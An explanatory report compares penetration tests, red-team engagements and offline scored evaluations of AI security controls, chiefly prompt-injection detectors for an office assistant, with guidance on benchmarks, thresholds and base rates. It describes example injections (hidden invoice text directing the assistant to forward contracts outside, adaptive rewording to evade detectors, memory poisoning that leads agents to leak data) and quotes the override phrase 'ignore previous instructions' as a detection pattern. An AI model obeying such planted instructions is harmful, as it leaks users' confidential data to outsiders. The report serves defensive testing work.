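# Penetration tests and red-team engagements compared with offline scored evaluations of a single AI security control

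## What the two kinds of test are

Organisations test the security of AI systems in two main ways. In a penetration test or a red-team engagement, people attack a whole working system for a limited time and report the weaknesses they exploited. In an offline scored evaluation, engineers run one protective part of the system on a fixed set of labelled examples, away from live users, and compute how often it gave the right answer.

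Penetration testing and red teaming come from ordinary computer security and are decades older than ChatGPT. Scored evaluation comes from machine learning, where researchers score almost every model. AI security adopted both practices at the same time, and people sometimes use the name of one for the other.

### The assistant and its detector

An AI security control is one part of an AI system meant to stop or detect attacks, such as a filter on the system's output or a rule about which tools the system may call. This report focuses mainly on detectors for prompt injection. A prompt injection is text planted in data that an AI system reads, written so that the system treats it as an instruction.

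This example uses invented figures. An office assistant built on a large language model (LLM), the kind of model behind ChatGPT, summarises email threads, looks things up and drafts replies for staff. It handles 2,000 tasks a day, and each task involves five tool outputs, which are the pieces of text that come back when the assistant opens a document, searches the web or reads a mailbox. Of the 10,000 tool outputs a day, 10 carry an injection, such as a line in white type on a supplier's invoice that tells the assistant to forward last month's contracts to an outside address.

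A detector screens every tool output and blocks any it flags before the assistant reads it. But the detector is only one obstacle between the white type and the contracts. The model may ignore the planted line. A tool rule may forbid mail to outside addresses, the employee's account may lack access to the contracts, or someone on the security team may notice an odd message in the logs. People who attack the whole system have to deal with all of these obstacles, which an evaluation of the detector leaves out.

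### Penetration tests

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists seven definitions of penetration testing in its glossary, taken from different publications. The fullest comes from SP 800-115, its guide to security testing. In that definition, evaluators mimic real-world attacks to find ways around the security features of an application, system or network. They often launch "real attacks on real systems and data" with the tools that actual attackers use. Most such tests also look for combinations of vulnerabilities that give more access than any single one would.

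Combinations of weaknesses matter a good deal for AI systems. Suppose a tester finds that the detector reads the body of a document but not its file name, that the assistant can send email without asking anyone, and that the logs leave out the recipients. None of these looks alarming alone, but together they let an outsider get the assistant to email him a contract. A labelled set of document texts would not contain that attack.

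*CHECK penetration testing*, the UK National Cyber Security Centre's (NCSC) page for its scheme of approved testing companies, describes a penetration test as a way to become confident that an IT system is secure, in which testers try to get past some or all of its defences as a real attacker would. NIST's wording is about finding ways in, while NCSC's is about giving the owner confidence. The two are easy to reconcile when the testers find something, but less so when they find nothing, because how much confidence a clean report deserves depends on what the testers tried.

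Both bodies treat a penetration test as limited. NIST's control on penetration testing, reproduced in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CA-8*, lists time, resources and skills among the constraints. It also distinguishes penetration testing from automated vulnerability scanning because people with demonstrable skill carry out penetration tests.

A penetration test is an authorised, time-limited attempt to break into a defined system, with the results reported as a list of vulnerabilities. Each entry, called a finding, describes a weakness that the testers demonstrated and includes the steps and evidence that show it. The authorisation is in the rules of engagement, a written agreement on what the testers may attack, how and when they may attack it, and when they must stop.

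### Red-team engagements

A red-team engagement is an authorised attempt to reach a set goal as a real adversary would, often without warning the defenders. It therefore tests detection and response as well as prevention.

Official sources make much the same distinction. NIST's *red team* entry, taken from a 2022 glossary for US national security systems, defines a red team as a group authorised to emulate a potential adversary against an enterprise's security posture. The team aims to show the impact of successful attacks and what works for the defenders, the "blue team", in an operational environment. Red-team exercises "extend the objectives of penetration testing" to the organisation's ability to mount an effective defence, according to a passage from NIST's catalogue of security controls reproduced by the compliance site ATO Pathways. These exercises can include technical attacks and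 social ones, such as emails, telephone calls or looking over someone's shoulder.

The most developed version is TIBER-EU, the European Central Bank (ECB) framework for red-team tests of financial institutions' critical live systems. The testers copy the tactics of real groups that threat intelligence has identified as a danger to the institution, and they target its people and processes as well as its technology. In the attestation template for these tests (ECB, 2020), the institution confirms that, as far as it knows, its defenders (the blue team) did not know about the test in advance. Afterwards, the testers disclose everything and replay the attack with the blue team.

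A penetration tester would try to list as many ways to abuse the office assistant as they could find in two weeks. A red team would get a goal, such as obtaining the contracts folder without anyone noticing. It would take the first path that worked and might leave other weaknesses unexplored. If the security team noticed a strange outgoing email on the second day and suspended the assistant's account, that would also be a result, and a good one for the organisation, even though the detector missed the initial injection.

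The distinction between penetration tests and red-team engagements is not always clear in practice. The ECB offers TIBER-EU, a self-described red-teaming framework, as a way to meet the requirement for "threat-led penetration tests" in the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act. The same exercise therefore has both names, even in a field with regulators and approved procedures. This report uses "engagement" for either one where the difference does not matter.

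### Offline scored evaluations

An offline scored evaluation, which engineers more often call a benchmark or an "eval", runs one control on a fixed dataset, away from live users, to compute repeatable numbers. Nobody changes the control or its settings during the run. Someone has already labelled each text in the dataset as an attack or as harmless, so a script can check the control's answers against the labels.

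The attacks in such a dataset form a static attack set, which is written before the test and does not change in response to the control. An engagement instead has an adaptive attacker, a person or program that changes its attacks in response to the control under test. If the detector flags an injection that begins "ignore your instructions", an adaptive attacker rewords it, translates it, or splits it across two documents.

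Four terms describe the numbers.

The **true-positive rate** is the share of attacks that a control flags. The assistant's detector has a true-positive rate of 70%, so it flags 7 of the day's 10 injections and misses 3.

The **false-positive rate** is the share of harmless inputs that a control flags. The detector's rate is 1%, and 9,990 of the 10,000 tool outputs are harmless, so it raises about 100 false alarms a day. The 70% rate produces far fewer flags because it applies only to the other 10 outputs.

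The detector is a classifier that gives each text a score, say between 0 and 1, and flags the text if the score passes a set threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but raises more false alarms. If a lower threshold moved the detector to a true-positive rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 2%, it would catch one more injection a day but also keep about 100 more harmless outputs from reaching the assistant. A true-positive rate is therefore close to meaningless without its false-positive rate, since a detector that flags everything catches 100% of attacks.

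The **attack success rate** is the share of attack goals judged to have been achieved within a stated number of attempts per goal. The judge is the person, rule or model that decides whether an attack succeeded. Suppose testers write 20 goals for the assistant, such as "send a contract to an outside address", and make up to five attempts at each. If the judge finds that 3 goals were reached, the attack success rate is 15% at five attempts.

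A detector that catches 70% of injections misses 30%, but the attack success rate can be lower or higher than 30%. It can be lower because an injection that gets past the detector can still fail if the model ignores it or a tool rule blocks the email. It can be higher because an attacker can try more than once. If each of five different injections had an independent 30% chance of getting past the detector, the chance that at least one would get past is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. This figure is only an illustration, because real attempts are not independent (a detector that misses one phrasing will often miss its near copies). Since the attack success rate depends on the number of attempts, it is hard to use without that number.

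### The tests side by side

| | Penetration test | Red-team engagement | Offline scored evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Target** | A defined system, such as the assistant with its tools and permissions | Whatever stands between the team and its goal, including staff and procedures | One fixed version of one control, such as the detector |
| **Timing** | An agreed window, often days or weeks | An agreed window, often longer; the defenders may not know the dates | Any time, and again after every change to the control |
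| **Who does it** | Skilled testers, usually from outside the team that built the system | Skilled attackers, with the defenders as unwitting participants | Engineers, or a script that they start |
| **Attacker behaviour** | Adaptive | Adaptive, and trying to stay unnoticed | Static |
| **Form of evidence** | A list of findings, with steps to reproduce them | An account of how far the team got and what the defenders noticed | Rates, such as 70% true positives at 1% false positives |
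| **Repeatability** | Low for the whole test; good for many single findings | Low, since surprise works only once | High: the same version, data and threshold give the same or nearly the same numbers |
| **Risk to live systems** | Real, though a test copy of the system reduces it | Highest, since the attack usually runs on live systems | Close to none, apart from the care that any real data in the dataset needs |

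To manage the live risk shown in the table, NCSC's *Assured CHECK Scheme Buyer's Guide* (2024) tells customers to have business continuity plans in place, to say in advance whether critical systems need special handling or out-of-hours testing, and to verify afterwards that the testers have removed whatever they created. Clean-up deserves more attention than usual when an AI assistant is involved, because an injection in a test document forgotten on a shared drive can still work when the assistant opens the document months later.

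Evidence from engagements can also include numbers. In its *AI security testing* guidance, OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software flaws, asks testers of AI agents to report how often each finding reproduces, because the same input can produce different behaviour from one run to the next. A finding might then read "worked in 4 of 10 tries". That 40% is the success rate of one attack on one system. It doesn't estimate how well the detector handles injections in general, so it should not be compared with the detector's 70%.

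### What people mean by "AI red teaming"

The term "red teaming" becomes less clear when applied to AI, because many people use "AI red teaming" to mean automated runs of stored prompts. These runs have more in common with an offline evaluation than with anything the ECB would call red teaming.

Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace the colour in "red team" to a war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. American planners reused the colours in Cold War simulations, and from the 1980s the National Security Agency had red teams assess the security of classified systems. In August 2023 the DEF CON hacker conference held a public "red team" contest in which thousands of people signed up to test eight language models. The tasks included getting a model to confidently state a wrong answer to a maths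 problem or to reveal a fake credit card number.

CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, used that contest to show how ambiguous the phrase had become. In cybersecurity, a red team tries to break in as a real attacker would, whereas the DEF CON contestants mostly typed prompts. CSET reported that some experts consider this closer to stress testing software than to red teaming in the older sense, and added that it favours safety (preventing harm from misuse or malfunction) over security (defence against malicious actors). It also warned regulators that without a shared definition, a requirement to "red-team" a model would be wide open to interpretation. A few months later, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) surveyed recent cases and the research literature in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* and still found significant open questions about the term's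 precise meaning. They were willing to keep it as a "big-tent idea", but thought that presenting it as a solution to every risk came close to security theatre.

Kumar, Zunger and colleagues (2025) drew eight lessons from red teaming more than 100 generative AI products at Microsoft. The third is that "AI red teaming is not safety benchmarking", though they see the two as complements. In other lessons, they write that automation can cover more of the range of risks but that the human element is crucial.

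The chip maker NVIDIA makes the longest case for the separation in *Defining LLM Red Teaming*, which builds on a study in which researchers, some from the company, interviewed dozens of people who attack language models for work or pleasure. The study found five common traits: red teaming seeks out limits, is never malicious, is manual, is a team effort, and proceeds with what the researchers call an alchemist mindset, a readiness to try things without a theory of why they should work. NVIDIA's own, broader definition covers systematic testing of AI models, and of systems that contain them, to identify vulnerabilities and behaviours that pose a threat or risk to the systems that run or use those models. The company divides red teaming into security red teaming, which concerns properties such as confidentiality and integrity and includes prompt injection when an attacker uses it to violate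 one of them, and content-based red teaming, which concerns unwanted output such as offensive text.

Red teamers look for new failures, and NVIDIA says the purpose of their work "isn't to quantify security". One occurrence is enough to show that a failure is possible, so repeatability has little value during the search. A benchmark reruns existing prompts, and according to NVIDIA, low scores reveal weaknesses but a perfect score doesn't show that a model is secure, because a developer can patch the model against public prompts or train on them. An organisation can largely avoid this problem by keeping its attack set private, but even a private set won't contain attacks invented after it was written.

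Although NVIDIA distinguishes red teaming from benchmarks most carefully, it also uses the term "red-teaming" in the name of garak (Generative AI Red-Teaming and Assessment Kit), a free tool that stores exploits found in one place and replays them against other models. Garak reports on more than 120 categories of vulnerability. OWASP's guidance also mixes the two kinds of test. It treats AI security testing as part of AI red teaming, and its procedure for prompt injection starts with a base set of known attacks. Testers tailor these attacks to the system, pair each one with an automatic check for success where possible, and run them all by script.

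By July 2025, Majumdar and colleagues were arguing for a meaning of "red teaming" broader than either kind of test here. They complained that much of the testing done under that name could be structured and automated, and they wanted to reserve the term for a critical-thinking exercise that starts before anyone builds the system and may ask whether the problem needs AI at all. This use of the term is respectable and has a military history, but it is of limited help to someone trying to work out what kind of evidence a vendor's "red team assessment" contains.

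### Classifying a test by target and attacker

A practical way to tell the two kinds of test apart is to ignore the label and check whether the target was one control or the whole system, and whether the attacker adapted to what the target did.

A test that runs a fixed set of attacks against one control is an offline scored evaluation, even if it is labeled a "red team" test, whereas in a penetration test or red-team engagement the attacker targets the whole system and adapts to it.

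Both facts are necessary because mixed cases are common. NIST's control on penetration testing allows for one such case, since it covers "systems or individual system components". A tester who spends a week rewriting injections until the office assistant's detector lets them through has attacked a single control adaptively. The findings are good evidence about the detector, but they don't show whether the assistant would have followed the injections, because the test didn't include an assistant.

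The opposite mixture is a stored attack set that a script runs against the whole system. OWASP's injection procedure mostly works this way. Testers send attacks through the system's own interface, so that the production filters are included, and plant some in the data that the assistant retrieves. The result covers more than the detector alone and is repeatable, but it only measures performance on attacks that somebody had already thought of. This is true even if the attacks are tailored to the system beforehand, because adaptation means responding to what happens during the test.

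Whether the attacker is human matters less than NVIDIA's word "manual" would suggest, because a program can adapt by rewriting its next injection based on the detector's response, and a contractor who pastes 500 prompts from a spreadsheet isn't adapting. The researchers arrived at "manual" by asking people how they worked. That method is fair for describing a craft but doesn't work well for sorting evidence.

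Reports often leave it unclear whether the attack set was static, in which case a reader can ask the testers for the log of attempts. The set was static if the later prompts would have been the same whatever the results of the earlier ones.

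## How to run an offline scored evaluation of one control

An offline scored evaluation of the office assistant's detector takes seven steps: fixing the version and settings, writing down what the detector must flag and pass, collecting inputs, labeling them, setting the threshold, running the detector, and saving every row. Most of the work and most of the mistakes involve the inputs.

Official guidance is recent and only partly applies. In January 2026, NIST published a notice, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, asking for comments on a three-part draft guide to choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. Nine countries and the EU published similar advice in *Best Practice* (2026), a document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Both documents are about language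 models rather than detectors, and the second leaves out adversarial testing, but its advice on data and records also applies well to detectors.

### Fix the version and settings

The evaluation tests one build of the detector with one set of settings. If the organisation hosts the detector itself, engineers should record the exact model file, the code that prepares text for it, the maximum input length and what happens to longer texts.

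The code that prepares the input can affect the results as much as the model does. Sheltron, an open detector from 2026, takes a label for the text's source. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) reports that changing this label from "other" to "tool result" cut the share of harmless outputs that Sheltron flagged on one benchmark from 85.6% to 4.4%.

Serving software can change results too. In *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) scored their own guard model through two set-ups with the same weights. False alarms on 3,599 harmless requests differed little (475 against 500), but the false-positive rate on harmless replies went from 2.6% to 4.3%. It is safest to test the detector through the same code and server that production uses.

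### Write down what it must flag and what it must pass

A workable definition for the assistant might be to flag any text in a tool output that is meant to make the assistant do something the user did not ask for. Hard cases must be decided before anyone collects data. A colleague's email containing "please forward this to Priya by Friday" should pass because it is an ordinary request between people. A security newsletter that quotes an injection as an example should probably pass too, though some organisations would accept that false alarm.

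The report should also state which attack goals the evaluation covers, because a detector's score can depend heavily on the mixture of goals. BIPIA, a public benchmark of injections planted in emails, tables and answers to coding questions, groups attacks by whether they make the system do something consequential, such as running code, make it perform an unrelated task, or change how it answers the user's own question. Someone who only cares about stolen contracts may reasonably exclude injections that ask for a poem.

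The organisation should also set a tolerable false-positive rate at this point, because after seeing the results it is tempting to pick whichever rate makes the detector look good.

### Collect inputs and label them

The best harmless inputs are the assistant's own tool outputs, copied at the point where the detector receives them, with all their field names, brackets and markup. Text from web pages or public chat logs is easier to get but much less informative.

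Recorded traffic will contain a few real injections. At the assistant's rate of 10 in 10,000, a sample of 5,000 outputs contains about 5, which someone has to find and relabel. If they stay labelled "harmless", each one the detector flags counts as a false positive. This makes little difference to a detector that raises 50 false alarms on the sample. But a much better detector might raise only 5, and flagging 3 or 4 of the mislabelled attacks would nearly double its measured false-positive rate.

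Testers plant attack text wherever an outsider could write, such as the body of an invoice, a file name or a calendar description. They fetch each document through the real tool so that it arrives in the usual format. It helps to draw attacks from several sources and record each one's source and goal. Whoever labels the texts should do so without seeing the detector's verdicts, and a second person should label the doubtful ones.

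### Set the threshold, run, and save every row

The evaluator has to set the threshold on data that is not used for the final score. The International Network calls tuning on the reported data one of the most common and consequential mistakes in such evaluations. It suggests using a handful of items for first experiments, then 70–80% of the rest for tuning and 20–30% for the final score, though it notes that absolute size matters more than the percentages. Those proportions suit people who are rewriting prompts for a language model, whereas a detector with a single threshold needs less tuning data.

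Suppose the organisation has 10,000 harmless tool outputs and has chosen a target false-positive rate of 1%. It uses 5,000 of them to set the threshold at the score that only 50 exceed. The detector then flags 62 of the other 5,000, so the organisation reports a false-positive rate of 1.2% and leaves the threshold unchanged. Choosing a threshold this way requires only harmless inputs, so all the attacks can stay in the test set.

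Engineers should split the data by source rather than by row. If one supplier's near-identical invoices appear in both halves, the halves are not independent.

A trial run on a few dozen rows will catch most bugs if someone reads the results. Detectors sometimes time out or return nothing usable, so the evaluation needs a rule for scoring rows with no verdict. If the production assistant still reads a text when the detector fails, an attack with no verdict is a miss. If it blocks the text, a harmless text with no verdict is a false alarm. Dropping these rows would score the detector as if it never failed.

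Each saved row should hold the exact input, its source, its label, the attack goal if there is one, the detector's raw score, the verdict and the time. Saving the raw score as well as the verdict lets anyone recompute the results at another threshold without running the detector again. The record of the run should include the detector version, the threshold, the preparation settings and the version of the evaluation code. The International Network also recommends tagging each run as a debugging, development or final run, which prevents an unlucky trial from being reported later as the official result.

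Repeating an old run is a good way to check the records. When Oblakov and colleagues scored their final test set, they also rescored three earlier sets, and all 18 summary figures matched the original ones to ten decimal places.

### When the control is a hosted service

Many organisations send text to a provider's detector and get a verdict back. They cannot pin the detector's version themselves, and the provider may change it without telling them.

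In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their own language models. None published enough for an outsider to confirm that the model being served was the one described in the safety documents. All nine offered versioned model names, but only five documented a name that stays tied to one version, and only two published a central list of which version each general-purpose name currently points to. These counts may not carry over to providers of injection detectors, but the paper's definition of a silent update explicitly includes an undisclosed change to a safety classifier.

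Changes seem fairly common. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports 37 suspected changes across 29 of the 189 hosted language models that researchers queried every hour for more than four months. The changes are unconfirmed because the two providers whose replies the paper describes would not share details, though one said it makes changes regularly.

The evaluator should request a dated version, avoid any name that means "latest", and check the contract for restrictions on testing. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine companies had terms that either restricted benchmarking or limited competitive use in ways that might discourage outside evaluation. The full run should finish within a few hours, and the saved rows should include the provider's raw response and any version string.

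After that, the organisation needs a way to notice when the detector changes. It can store perhaps 200 inputs from the evaluation and send them again just before the full run, just after it, and daily from then on. Texts with scores close to the threshold are the most useful because a small change in the detector will change their verdicts first. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) applies the same idea to language models, using "border inputs" for which the model's output varies between two options, and reports detecting subtle changes at a thirtieth of the cost of alternatives. Results from hosted systems normally vary a little, so it makes sense to send the stored inputs several times on the first day to measure that variation.

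If the verdicts change by more than that, the old score no longer describes the service, and the full evaluation has to run again. *AI Assurance* (2026) argues for this kind of continuous testing because ordinary monitoring only looks for errors and slow responses, and a detector can get worse without causing either.

### Liu's test of fifteen injection detectors

Liu's October 2026 study closely matches the assistant's situation. It covers fifteen downloadable injection detectors and two general language models prompted to do the same job. Liu wanted to find out whether scores on public benchmarks predict how a detector behaves when it screens the tool outputs of an agent, which is an AI system that uses tools, as the assistant does.

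Liu needed tool outputs that were certain to be harmless. AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates a workplace, a bank, a travel service and a Slack workspace, provides user tasks and the correct sequence of tool calls for each. Liu ran those calls in the simulation, with no planted attacks and no language model, and recorded what every tool returned. All 339 outputs from 97 tasks were therefore harmless and needed no labelling. Leaving out the model also keeps compute low and makes the replay repeatable, since a model might call different tools on each run.

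Liu planted an attack in every place in the simulation that an attacker could write to, then replayed the same calls. Outputs that differed from those in the clean run contained attack text, and the rest were harmless. For the office assistant, the calls might be "search the mailbox", "open the invoice" and "look up the supplier". If the white-type line is in the invoice, only the second output changes, so only that one is labelled "attack".

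Liu first tried to label outputs by searching each one for the attack text. AgentDojo re-wraps long lines when it writes out a result, so the search missed one multi-line attack, and every output that carried it was labeled "harmless". Detectors that correctly flagged those outputs would have been scored as raising false alarms. Comparing replays avoids this problem, but on real systems timestamps and random identifiers also change between runs, so engineers have to freeze or strip them first.

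The same method gave 1,533 harmless outputs from τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a retailer and an airline. τ-bench has no places for attacks, so Liu inserted attack texts from a separate collection, InjecAgent, into product names, which a marketplace seller could plausibly write. BIPIA was the third test set.

The table gives results, in percent, for seven of the detectors. The first two columns use each detector's default threshold on clean AgentDojo outputs. The other three give the true-positive rate at the threshold that produces 1% false positives on that benchmark.

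| Detector | Harmless outputs flagged | Tasks stopped | AgentDojo attacks caught | τ-bench attacks caught | BIPIA attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 29.5 | 59.8 | 2.1 | 52.7 | 95.1 |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1 | 69.1 | 0.5 | 10.1 | 0.7 |
| Prismor | 6.5 | 17.5 | 72.2 | 15.2 | 4.0 |
| Sheltron | 10.6 | 28.9 | 20.1 | 95.2 | 57.2 |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6 | 2.1 | 69.4 | 57.9 | 10.4 |
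| Wolf Defender | 0.9 | 3.1 | 73.8 | 90.8 | 3.5 |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0 | 0.0 | 82.2 | 100.0 | 37.7 |

Someone choosing a detector by its BIPIA results would pick PIGuard, which catches 95.1% of the injections in BIPIA but 2.1% of those in AgentDojo at the same false-positive rate. At its default threshold, PIGuard catches 73.1% of the AgentDojo attacks but also flags 20% of the harmless outputs. It gives the harmless message "Password updated." the maximum score of 1.00. Raising the threshold enough to let most such messages through also lets almost every attack through.

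Liu used Kendall's rank correlation to measure how well detector rankings carry over from one benchmark to another. It compares every pair of detectors and checks whether both benchmarks put them in the same order. The correlation is 1 if the benchmarks always agree and 0 if they agree as often as they disagree. The correlation between BIPIA and AgentDojo is 0.01, so of the 105 pairs that 15 detectors make, about 53 are in the same order and 52 in the opposite order, which is close to what chance would produce. The correlation is 0.28 between AgentDojo and τ-bench and 0.31 between BIPIA and τ-bench. None of the three is statistically significant.

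Rankings by false-positive rate were much more consistent, with a correlation of 0.67 between AgentDojo and τ-bench. False-positive rates on ordinary prose did not predict the τ-bench ranking. ProtectAI v2 flagged 1.2% of business emails and 0.5% of web pages, but 30.1% of AgentDojo outputs and 66.9% of τ-bench outputs.

The "tasks stopped" column is probably the most useful part of the study to copy, because each task has several tool outputs and a false alarm on any one of them can stop the task. PIGuard flagged 29.5% of harmless outputs (about 100 of 339), which would stop 59.8% of tasks (58 of 97). For the office assistant, with five outputs per task, a 1% false-positive rate would stop 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9%, of tasks if false alarms were independent, which is about 98 of the day's 2,000. The real number would be somewhat lower because false alarms tend to occur together in the same tasks.

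Detection rates also varied widely by attack goal, which an average doesn't show. On BIPIA's unrelated-task injections, PIGuard caught 93%, the next best approach caught 39%, and the rest caught at most 20%. Sheltron caught 87% of attacks that changed the answer to the user's question but only 16% of one group of coding attacks.

#### The training-data audit

PIGuard's developers published its training data, so Liu could search it for BIPIA's text, ignoring differences in spacing and capital letters. The data contained 1,116 full BIPIA inputs, including 65 of the 75 text attacks in BIPIA's training half and 31% of the clean emails. It contained none of the attacks in the test half, which is the only half used for PIGuard's 95.1% score. But the same generator produced both halves by inserting attacks into the same kinds of document, so the score shows how PIGuard performs on the kind of input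 it was trained on.

A second comparison suggests that memorised attack text is not the main reason. The same training data contained 53 of InjecAgent's 62 attacks, but as short prompts rather than inside tool outputs. On τ-bench, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs containing one of those 53 attacks and 55.8% of the outputs containing one of the other 9. Horizon-Labs led on both agent benchmarks. It had no detectable overlap with any of the test sets, but its developers had trained it on documents and tool responses with planted instructions.

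Liu concludes that the form of the training inputs determines where a detector works. This fits the data and is a sensible guide for buyers, but the evidence for it is limited. Only two of the fifteen detectors had training data open enough to audit, and those two also differ in age and size. The comparison group of nine unseen attacks is also small.

#### The study's limits

Both agent benchmarks are simulations with tidy records. Real tool outputs are messier, so Liu expects the absolute numbers to change in deployment. The study doesn't include commercial hosted detectors, and its search for overlap finds only exact copies. All the attacks are static, so the detection rates are upper bounds on those an adaptive attacker would face.

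Liu also set each 1% threshold on the same harmless outputs used for scoring, which favours the detectors, as the paper acknowledges. The AgentDojo test has 585 harmless outputs, so 1% is between five and six of them, and a few unusual outputs can shift the threshold a lot. One prompted language model's 55.3% detection rate had a confidence interval from about 27% to 75%. The gap between PIGuard's 95.1% and 2.1% is far too large for this uncertainty to explain, but a difference of a few points between detectors shouldn't decide a purchase.

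### Common failures and their signs

**Test data that resembles the training data can inflate the score.** PIGuard's BIPIA score is one example, and Fomin (2026) measured the effect directly in *When Benchmarks Lie*. Fomin trained attack classifiers on 18 datasets and scored them by AUC, the chance that a random attack gets a higher score than a random harmless text. One model had an AUC of 0.996 when the test texts came from the same datasets as the training texts. When Fomin left each dataset out of training in turn and tested on it, the AUC fell to 0.912. The classifier therefore ranked 0.4% of attack and harmless text pairs wrongly in the first test and 8.8% in the second.

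One cause is that six of the datasets contained only attacks and five only harmless texts, so a classifier could do well by recognising the dataset. Fomin trained another classifier to identify which dataset a text came from, and it was right 96.6% of the time. A near-perfect score that drops when a whole source is left out is a warning sign of this problem. If no one has tried leaving out a source, the near-perfect score is reason enough to check for it.

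A test set may not be independent of a guard's training data even after exact copies are removed. Oblakov and colleagues report that their guard caught all but 4 of 4,417 Russian prompt injections (99.9%), and that at least 27.1% of the set overlapped its training data. Removing the overlapping rows barely changed the score. They still decline to treat it as an independent estimate, rightly, because the training data drew on the same upstream collection as the test set. The guard caught 88% of the same items translated into English. The lower score could reflect the lack of exact copies or the guard's weaker English.

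**A false-positive rate can be misleading if the harmless test inputs don't resemble ordinary use.** *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) corrects this mistake from its first version. The detector looks for agents that have been tricked, through planted memories, into leaking data. The first version measured its false-positive rate on sessions in which the agent had resisted a planted attack. When tested on ordinary sessions, the detector flagged every one in which the agent looked something up in its memory and then sent an email, such as checking a deadline and emailing the team.

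An evaluation can mislead when its harmless set differs from its attack set in some way unrelated to attacks, such as when one is prose and the other is database records. Measuring the false-positive rate separately for each harmless source is a quick check. ProtectAI v2's rate was 1% on emails and 30% on tool outputs, a difference that an average would hide.

**A threshold tuned on the test set** is often visible in the report itself. A threshold chosen in advance will almost never produce exactly 1.0% false positives on new data, so a round rate usually means someone chose the threshold using the test inputs. Tuning can also happen slowly, when a team checks every new version against the same test set and keeps the best. Oblakov and colleagues say that three of their test sets influenced development in this way and that nobody recorded how often.

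The developers had reserved a fourth set, which they scored once after freezing the model. The model flagged 40 of 71 harmless replies (56%), compared with 4% and 19% on two of the earlier sets. Tuning doesn't account for the whole increase, because the reserved replies were unusual in that they continued role-plays an attack had started. Few developers publish such an unflattering result about their own product, and these developers could measure it only because they had kept a set back.

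When the people who built a control also write its test dataset, they tend to write attacks that the control can measure, even without meaning to, because they know what it measures. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) proposes seven detection techniques, one of which, d027, looks for a sudden change of writing style inside a document. That detector scored a perfect F1 of 1.000 on a synthetic benchmark released with the paper. (F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of flags that were correct.) The paper's July 2026 revision states that the benchmark was "constructed with knowledge of what the d027 and d028 detectors measure".

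The attacks in that benchmark were commands in capital letters, which stand out from business prose. Munirathinam then built 50 new documents, 30 of them with attacks phrased like the surrounding text. The style detector's F1 fell from 1.000 to 0.000. A combination of detectors still caught 22 of the 30, for an F1 of 0.815. That score implies two false alarms among the 20 harmless documents, or a false-positive rate of 10%. This is a good reason to ask for the detection and false-positive rates instead of F1.

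The usual signs that a dataset favors the control are a perfect score, a first release alongside the control, and attacks that share some surface feature. Where outside datasets exist, the ranking is worth recomputing on those alone. Oblakov and colleagues did this for their guard, which fell from third of 35 to fifth.

### Controls that follow a fixed rule

Some controls don't need a score. Suppose the assistant also has a rule against sending anything outside the company without the employee's confirmation. The rule allows or blocks each tool call based on a few facts about it, so testers can list the possible cases and check them all.

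Suppose one tool sends email, another forwards email and a third shares files. The recipients can be all inside the company, all outside, mixed, or unreadable, and the employee either has or hasn't confirmed. That makes 3 × 4 × 2 = 24 cases. The team writes down the correct answer for each, runs all 24, and expects the control to get every one right.

If the permission rule gets 23 of 24 cases right, calling it 96% accurate would be misleading. Suppose it lets a forwarded email with mixed recipients go out without confirmation. An attacker who discovers this can add one colleague to the recipient list and get through every time. The team should fix this defect before release and keep the case as a permanent test. A wrongly blocked call is a defect too. A detector that misses 30% of injections may still be worth running, because no detector catches everything and attackers still face other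 obstacles, but a permission rule should pass every case on its list.

The main weakness is that the list may be incomplete. Testers can easily forget the blind-copy field, a calendar invitation that sends email automatically, or an outside domain that begins with the company's name. The 24 cases also don't cover tools added later, so each new tool or permission requires extending the list and running it again. Rules that depend on earlier events, such as "no outside email after opening a contract", need tests of whole sequences, and the number of sequences grows quickly.

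Some rule-based controls still need a scored evaluation. Munirathinam's software, for example, includes fixed text patterns that match phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". The patterns are as deterministic as any permission rule, but nobody can list all the ways to phrase an attack. Across three outside collections with 8,276 attacks, the patterns caught 63%. They caught about 92% of explicit commands to override instructions, but only about 37% of subtle injections. A rule such as "never send confidential material" also needs a scored evaluation if a classifier decides what is confidential. In that case the team can split the test, enumerating what the rule does with each possible verdict and scoring the classifier.

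## How to read the score

In the evaluation, the office assistant's detector flags 70% of attacks and 1% of harmless tool outputs. The security team can't work out from these two rates alone how many alarms it will have to read, or how far off the rates might be.

### From rates to alarms

The detector raises about 100 false alarms and 7 real ones a day, so its precision, the share of alarms that are real, is 6.5%. At two minutes per alarm, the review takes about three and a half hours a day, and the reviewer reads 15 alarms for every attack found.

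Precision is this low because harmless outputs outnumber attacks by 999 to 1, even though the detector is 70 times more likely to flag an attack than a harmless output. The share of inputs that are attacks is called the base rate, and precision depends heavily on it. In the table, only the number of injections changes, while the detector and the 10,000 daily outputs stay the same.

| Injections a day | Caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
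|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 100 | 0.7% |
| 10 | 7 | 100 | 6.5% |
| 100 | 70 | 99 | 41% |
| 5,000 | 3,500 | 50 | 98.6% |

The last row represents a test set in which half the examples are attacks. A vendor who computes precision on such a set can truthfully report 98.6%, even though 93% of the same detector's alarms in this office will be false.

*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) considers a defence that prevents 90% of attacks and interferes with 1% of harmless interactions. Its precision is 47.6% if 1% of interactions are attacks and 8.3% if 0.1% are. Because organisations rarely know their base rate exactly, the paper recommends stating the assumed rate and reporting precision over a plausible range of rates.

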